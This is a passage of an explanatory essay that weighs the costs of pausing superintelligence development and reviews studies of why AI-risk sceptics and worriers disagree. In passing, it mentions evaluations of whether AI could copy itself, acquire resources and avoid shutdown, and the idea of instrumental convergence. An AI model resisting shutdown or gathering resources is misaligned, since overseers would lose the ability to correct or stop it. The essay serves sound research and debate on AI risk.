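About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the danger is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger by more than 0.0075 × 0.8/0.9925, or about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the danger at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The break-even falls to about 0.4 points at that level, and is about 0.7 at a p of 5%. So two people who disagree widely about the danger can need almost the same yearly improvement to justify waiting, and r is what they most need to know.

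The death rate matters more. Using Bostrom's 2.5% instead of 0.75% raises the break-even at a p of 20% to about 2.1 points. His rate corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years, while 0.75% is the rate over the coming year, which is low because many people are young. The lower figure suits a short delay, but over several decades today's population would age and its death rate would rise. For a very old person with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the break-even is almost 9 points, so the old might reasonably want to hurry.

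The calculation leaves out the value of the year spent waiting. If a launch today would kill everyone, waiting gives them another year of ordinary life. With 1,400 years at stake, including that year lowers the break-even only from 0.60 to about 0.53 points. That year would matter more if superintelligence extended life by less.

The calculation also leaves out future people. Someone who counts them all cares less about how many individuals die during a delay than about whether humanity survives it, so for them d is roughly the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1%, they would wait for an improvement of only 0.08 points. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly weighs a one-off danger from AI against a background danger that builds up over time. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity,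 and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Finally, r changes over time. Suppose p starts at 20% and safety work removes 2 points in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The best choice is then to wait two years. But if safety work removed nothing in the first year and 5 points in the second, someone who looked only one year ahead would launch immediately, even though waiting two years would be better.

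### A pause that never ends

All these calculations assume that people can launch superintelligence after waiting. In a post of 30 November 2026, wolajacy calls the present the best chance to build it and doubts that people could do so later, because investors may not return once the momentum is gone. The result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, in which only the slow improvement of computer chips would advance AI.

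The break-even calculation can include the risk that a pause lasts far longer than planned. Suppose a one-year pause would lower p from 20% to 15%, and let q be the chance that development never resumes in the lifetime of people alive today. If ordinary lives count for little compared with very long ones, waiting is better only when q is below about 5%. For someone who counts all future people, the limit is about 6% if never building superintelligence would deprive humanity of most of its future. For that person, though, q is the chance that development never resumes at all, which is much less likely than a halt lasting one lifetime.

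Grace (2026) answered the same worry that month in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks the risk of a very long halt is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could be so beneficial. She compares the worry to that of a burning person who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation.

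wolajacy's own premises support Grace to some extent. If chips keep improving, each new attempt to build superintelligence needs less investment, so an AI winter would end. That points to a long delay rather than a permanent one. But a long delay can still be very costly for people alive now. At a constant death rate of 0.75%, about 14% of them would die within 20 years, and the pause would have to lower p from 20% to about 7% to make up for it. Since the population would also age, the true requirement is stricter.

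A pause can also include a way to end it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on new capabilities and resume if the others don't follow. Its staff would move to safety work and products, so the company would keep its team and revenue. This weakens the argument that a pause would lose momentum, although investors might still leave. An agreement that every country joined would have no such automatic end. Bostrom suggests that it could drag on if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting and so keep postponing the launch.

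Bostrom and *AI pause the case for ASAP* also disagree about timing. Bostrom would save the pause for a late stage, and fears that people would see an early one as pointless and refuse the next. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment and that pausing once would make a later pause more likely, so it treats an early pause as practice.

### Which inputs are values

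| Input | Belief or value? |
|---|---|
| Chance that a launch kills everyone (p) | Belief |
| Yearly reduction in danger (r) | Belief |
| Death rate while people wait (d) | Belief, mostly well measured |
| Chance that a pause never ends (q) | Belief |
| Length and quality of life after success | Belief about what would happen, and a value judgement about how good it is |
| Curvature (γ) | Both |
| Weight on future people | Value |
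| Weight on the distant future and on the worst off | Value |

None of these inputs is a preference for allowing or restricting technology as such. Someone could add one by multiplying the deaths a launch causes by an error weight, as in the first section's threshold rule, but they would then have to defend that weight openly. The table already covers most of what Bostrom and his critics disagree about.

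A default still matters when r is unknown. Suppose the evidence shows only that a year of safety research would remove between 0 and 2 points of danger. For existing people, with p at 20%, the break-even of 0.6 lies inside that range, and there is no track record to show where in the range the true value falls. A person who considers every value equally likely can use the average, 1 point, and wait. Another person might think that research on today's systems will probably be useless for superintelligence, put the average at 0.3 and go ahead.

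A precautionary default would require developers to show that waiting would achieve too little, while a proactionary default would require halt advocates to show that it would achieve enough. The choice of default matters much less for someone who counts all future people and thinks a permanent halt very unlikely, because most of the range already favours waiting.

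## What studies show about the AI camps, 2023 to 2026

If temperament divides halt advocates from accelerationists, the two groups should also disagree about nuclear power, gene editing and genetically modified crops, and evidence about AI should do little to change the policy they want. If beliefs about AI divide them, people who think AI is equally dangerous should mostly want the same policy, and should change their minds about policy when their estimates of the danger change.

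The predictions do not fully separate temperament from belief. People may ignore new evidence because they have a fixed temperament or because they believe it has no bearing on the danger. General pessimism about technology can also be mistaken for temperament. Since 2023, researchers have studied parts of the question among forecasters, AI experts, podcast guests and the American public.

### Eight weeks of argument

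In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

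Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. It also recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The paper also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

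The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

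At the start, the median forecast was 25% among the worried participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised them, but three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about the risk itself, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived.

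The participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, both during the project and afterwards, so misunderstanding does not explain why they failed to converge. Temperament, in the sense of how heavily someone weighs each kind of error, does not explain it either, because it affects what people do about a probability, and the participants disagreed about the probability itself.

Under the threshold rule, if a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as AI's benefits would be good, a person with an error weight of 1 should restrict AI when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%. With that weight, the worried person, who puts the chance at 20%, should restrict AI, and the sceptic, who puts it at 0.12%, should allow it. The sceptic would want a restriction only with an error weight above 8, and the worried person would allow AI only with one below 1/25. Their error weights would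 have to differ by a factor of about 200 to cancel out the difference in their forecasts.

However, the institute chose these people because they disagreed about the probability, so the size of the gap between them isn't evidence of how halt advocates and accelerationists differ in general. A group chosen for opposing views on a pause might have included people with similar forecasts. The project can still show why the gap was so hard to close.

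### The search for evidence that would settle it

Participants and staff came up with about 250 questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, might bring the two sides closer to agreement. The best question was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

Learning whether METR had found these abilities would only slightly narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. The worried member put the danger at 22.9% and would raise this to 30.5% if METR found them, or lower it to 19.4% if it did not. The sceptic started at 0.20% and would hardly change this either way. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap would shrink by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

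Most of that narrowing would come from the worried participants relaxing slightly if AI still lacked these abilities in 2030. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but considered this finding very unlikely. So the sceptics were open to evidence, but they wanted to see AI do something dangerous and were not persuaded by theoretical arguments that it would.

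Some evidence would have driven the groups further apart, because they disagreed about what it meant. If several leading safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, most of the worried participants would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not change their forecasts. Participants also disagreed about an AI-driven economic boom, with growth of more than 15% in a single year. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought a boom would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that such AI had arrived.

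These figures depend on people predicting how they would react to events, which they may do badly. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet some lowered them during the project because governments had started to take notice.

### A thousand years of AI

The groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in life satisfaction.

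| Forecast | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A disaster caused by AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| One between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| One between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At least one within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

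(The forecasts for separate periods do not add up to the total because each figure is a median.)

The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing a disaster on this scale, so they were not simply relaxed about technology. They expected the danger to come slowly. They thought robots would lag behind software, companies would take a long time to adopt new systems, and people would react to warning signs. Three of the 11 did not expect AI ever to replace humans as the main force. These beliefs about how fast the world changes would lead even a cautious person to oppose an immediate halt.

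Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining disagreement goes deeper than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, because the arrival of humans had wiped out so many large animals.

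This is a dispute about the burden of proof for beliefs rather than actions. Each side starts from its own expectation and asks the other for evidence. One of the worried participants explained how this affects estimates of the risk. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, as Max More did in 2023. Worried people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities. If each list has four independent conditions at 50% each (invented figures), the sceptics' method gives about a 6% chance of extinction, and the other gives about a 6% chance of survival.

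A preference for one starting point could itself be a lasting trait, and so a kind of temperament. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments about AI may also distrust them about climate or economics. The institute lists this as a question for future research. But such a trait would not favour the same default for every technology. A person who relies on track records will be relaxed about AI and about nuclear power, which has a long record, but could be wary of a new medicine in a class of drugs that has often proved harmful.

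In their summary of the project, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute say that the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, so they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experiences. These are impressions of only 22 people, but if they are right, they count slightly against the idea that fear of AI comes from general caution, since the Basel and Berlin study weakly linked openness to taking more risks and conscientiousness to taking fewer.

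### A forecast is not a policy

Rosenberg and colleagues measured forecasts but did not ask whether participants supported a halt. Several sceptics considered their own forecasts alarming. One wrote that a 1% risk was high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high".

That remark makes sense under the threshold rule. Anyone who counts the harm, after weighting, as more than 99 times the benefit will restrict AI whether the chance of harm is 1% or 25%, so the argument about forecasts does not affect their decision. Forecasts alone therefore cannot identify the camps. A sceptic with this view may be closer to a halt advocate than to Marc Andreessen, and a worried participant might oppose a halt because they expect it to fail, as several people in the 2023 debate on pausing AI did.

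### Checking the forecasts against events

Many of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* puts the number at 38 out of 172, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 169 participants and questions settled by mid-2025, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

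At least one forecast about AI was far too slow. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

The superforecasters should now move towards the experts' view of the danger only if they thought AI was safe because it would be slow at tasks like mathematics. In the adversarial collaboration, progress in most AI abilities did little to close the gap between the two groups, because a sceptic can accept that AI does mathematics brilliantly and still expect people to keep it under control. Equal accuracy across 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, also gives no strong reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100.

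### What podcast guests disagree about

The forecasters were a small group selected for their opposing views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines a much larger collection of arguments, made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often features AI researchers and executives. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

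The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and classify each premise as factual (about the present), forecast (about the future), causal (one thing leads to another), evaluative (what is good or bad) or definitional (what a word means). The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the root of each disagreement, a conflict that would remain even if the others were resolved.

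On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. The table shows the average share of each type of premise in the arguments and among the roots of disagreement. The examples come from one pair of computer scientists, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements | LeCun and Yampolskiy |
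|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | Can many good AIs make a failure recoverable? |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | Does the history of countermeasures apply when there is no second chance? |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | No dispute, since both regard extinction as unacceptable |

Causal premises and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, and values for about a ninth. Guests who discussed jobs also disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes. Values seemed to matter more in discussions of AI companions. One guest might say that a chatbot reduces loneliness, and another might agree but deny that a friendship with a machine is worth having. The sample for that debate was small, however, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

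This is good evidence that people who argue in public about whether AI will destroy humanity argue mainly about how AI will behave. It is weaker evidence about defaults. Most of the guests' conclusions concerned how dangerous AI is, and people who disagree about that will naturally cite causes and forecasts. A debate about whether to ban superintelligence while the danger is unknown might depend more on values. Speakers also left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. A guest who assumes that innovators should not have to prove safety may never say so, and an opponent may not notice the assumption.

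Koçak and colleagues reply that participants in the adversarial collaboration had months to bring out hidden values, and their dispute still proved to be about causes and forecasts. But the organisers asked for probabilities, so participants who considered a wrongful restriction much worse than a wrongful permission had little occasion to say so.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also suggests that beliefs about what AI is contribute to the disagreement. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't control. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources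 and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Those experts might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may not have read them because they already found the subject far-fetched. The adversarial collaboration gives some support to the second explanation, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and stayed sceptical. But most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and they may have held firmer views than an engineer who has never thought about the question.

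### Innovation and precaution among the American public

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, came closer than the other researchers to asking people about defaults. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 American adults from a commercial panel, matched to the census by age, sex, education, race and region. To measure precaution, they asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. To measure support for innovation, they asked whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should be free to innovate while planning intelligently for AI's side effects.

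They also asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new ones. The table shows how much people's answers, on seven-point scales, differed with each additional point on each of these questions, controlling for the other questions and for characteristics such as sex, education and party.

| One more point towards | Support for developing AI | Concern about AI's effects |
|---|---|---|
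| Scientists should understand all the problems first | −0.07 | +0.22 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | +0.38 | −0.17 |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | +0.22 | −0.17 |

The most surprising result is the weak link between precaution and opposition to AI. The model predicts that someone who strongly agrees that scientists must understand all the problems first will support AI's development only about 0.4 points less, on the seven-point scale, than a similar person who strongly disagrees. The same comparison for freedom to innovate gives a difference of about 2.3 points. Many Americans who accept a demanding precautionary rule for releasing AI apparently still want companies to develop it.

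People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were more favourable to AI, and women were less favourable than men. Political party made no clear difference to support for AI development. Steve Fuller had forecast that attitudes to technology would cut across left and right, and the party result fits his forecast better than the answers from Fresno in the 1990s did.

The survey cannot separate temperament from beliefs about AI, because its statements on innovation and precaution both mention AI or its makers. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will want scientists to understand it first, whatever they think about other technologies such as pesticides. The two statements, as worded, are also easy to agree with together, since people can want scientists to study the problems and still trust companies to plan for them.

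The question about science is more general, and people with more faith in science were more favourable to AI. Palm and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and others, in which general scepticism about technology, measured with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", strongly predicted people's views on using AI. So some members of the public probably do carry an attitude from one technology to the next. But that attitude may consist of beliefs, such as that companies put profit before people. Supporting the use of AI in ordinary life is also different from having a view on superintelligence.

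### Whose minds a public event changed

Nate Soares, who wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, spoke about his book at Harvard in March 2026. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin interviewed him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how audience members rated the risk before and after the roughly hour-long event. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

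The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The change varied with how much people already knew, although all the groups started with similar estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

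Newcomers' beliefs about AI can therefore change a lot in an hour, at least when they answer a questionnaire immediately afterwards. The result is less informative about the ten experts, who are too few to generalize from and had probably heard the arguments before. People who have already taken an argument into account should not change their minds when they hear it again, whatever their temperament.

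The size of the effect is also open to doubt. The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody gave a comparable talk in favour of acceleration. In the nanotechnology experiment, readers with different values moved in opposite directions after reading a balanced account, and a more mixed audience at Harvard might have done the same. Kestin and Soares did not measure values or ask about a halt, so it is unknown whether the people who became more worried also wanted a different policy.

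### The same people and other technologies

None of these researchers asked the same people about AI and about nuclear power, gene editing or genetically modified crops. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every cause of extinction they considered, including nuclear weapons and engineered or natural diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI, where the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

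This suggests that the experts had both a general tendency to expect disaster and a particular belief about AI. It is little evidence of their default attitude to new technology, because a person can expect nuclear war and still favour nuclear power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky are alarmed about AI but enthusiastic about most other technologies, though two people are too few to show what halt advocates in general think.

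A study that could separate the explanations would start by choosing people for the policy they want. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, several hundred who have publicly opposed restrictions on AI, and a random sample of the public. They would then take these steps:

1. Ask each person how likely AI, nuclear power, gene editing and modified crops are to do serious harm, how large the harm and the benefit would be, and whether holding the technology back would prevent the harm.
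2. Ask whether companies may go ahead with each technology if studies cannot settle whether it is safe.
3. Describe an imaginary technology with a fixed harm and benefit, and find the probability of harm at which the person would start to restrict it.
4. Give a random half of each group reassuring evidence about AI and the other half alarming evidence, then ask about AI again.
5. Repeat the questions a year later.

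The third step measures the error weight directly. If the harm is nine times the benefit, a person who starts restricting the technology at a 5% probability of harm has an error weight of 0.95/(0.05 × 9), or about 2.1. Someone who waits until 30% has an error weight of about 0.26. If halt advocates and accelerationists gave similar answers, temperament could hardly explain their disagreement about AI.

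| If the camps differ mainly in | Views on other technologies | People with similar beliefs about AI | After new evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Halt advocates want more restrictions | Still disagree about a halt | Estimates may move, but views on a halt mostly stay the same |
| Beliefs about AI | Little difference between the camps | Mostly agree | Views on a halt follow the estimates |
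| General pessimism about technology | Halt advocates want more restrictions | Mostly agree | Views on a halt follow the estimates |

Each study described above includes part of this design, but none includes all of it. Rosenberg and colleagues measured beliefs in detail without asking about policy, Palm and colleagues asked about defaults only for AI, and Kestin and Soares tested an argument on an audience that already took the danger seriously.

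Researchers would need to describe the imaginary technology carefully. Halt advocates may allow modified crops and forbid superintelligence because only superintelligence could end humanity, so the harm in the example has to be limited and the same for everyone. The technology also must not resemble AI, or people would answer with AI in mind. Researchers should ask about the other technologies before mentioning AI, because a person who has just defended a ban on superintelligence may want to sound consistent about crops.
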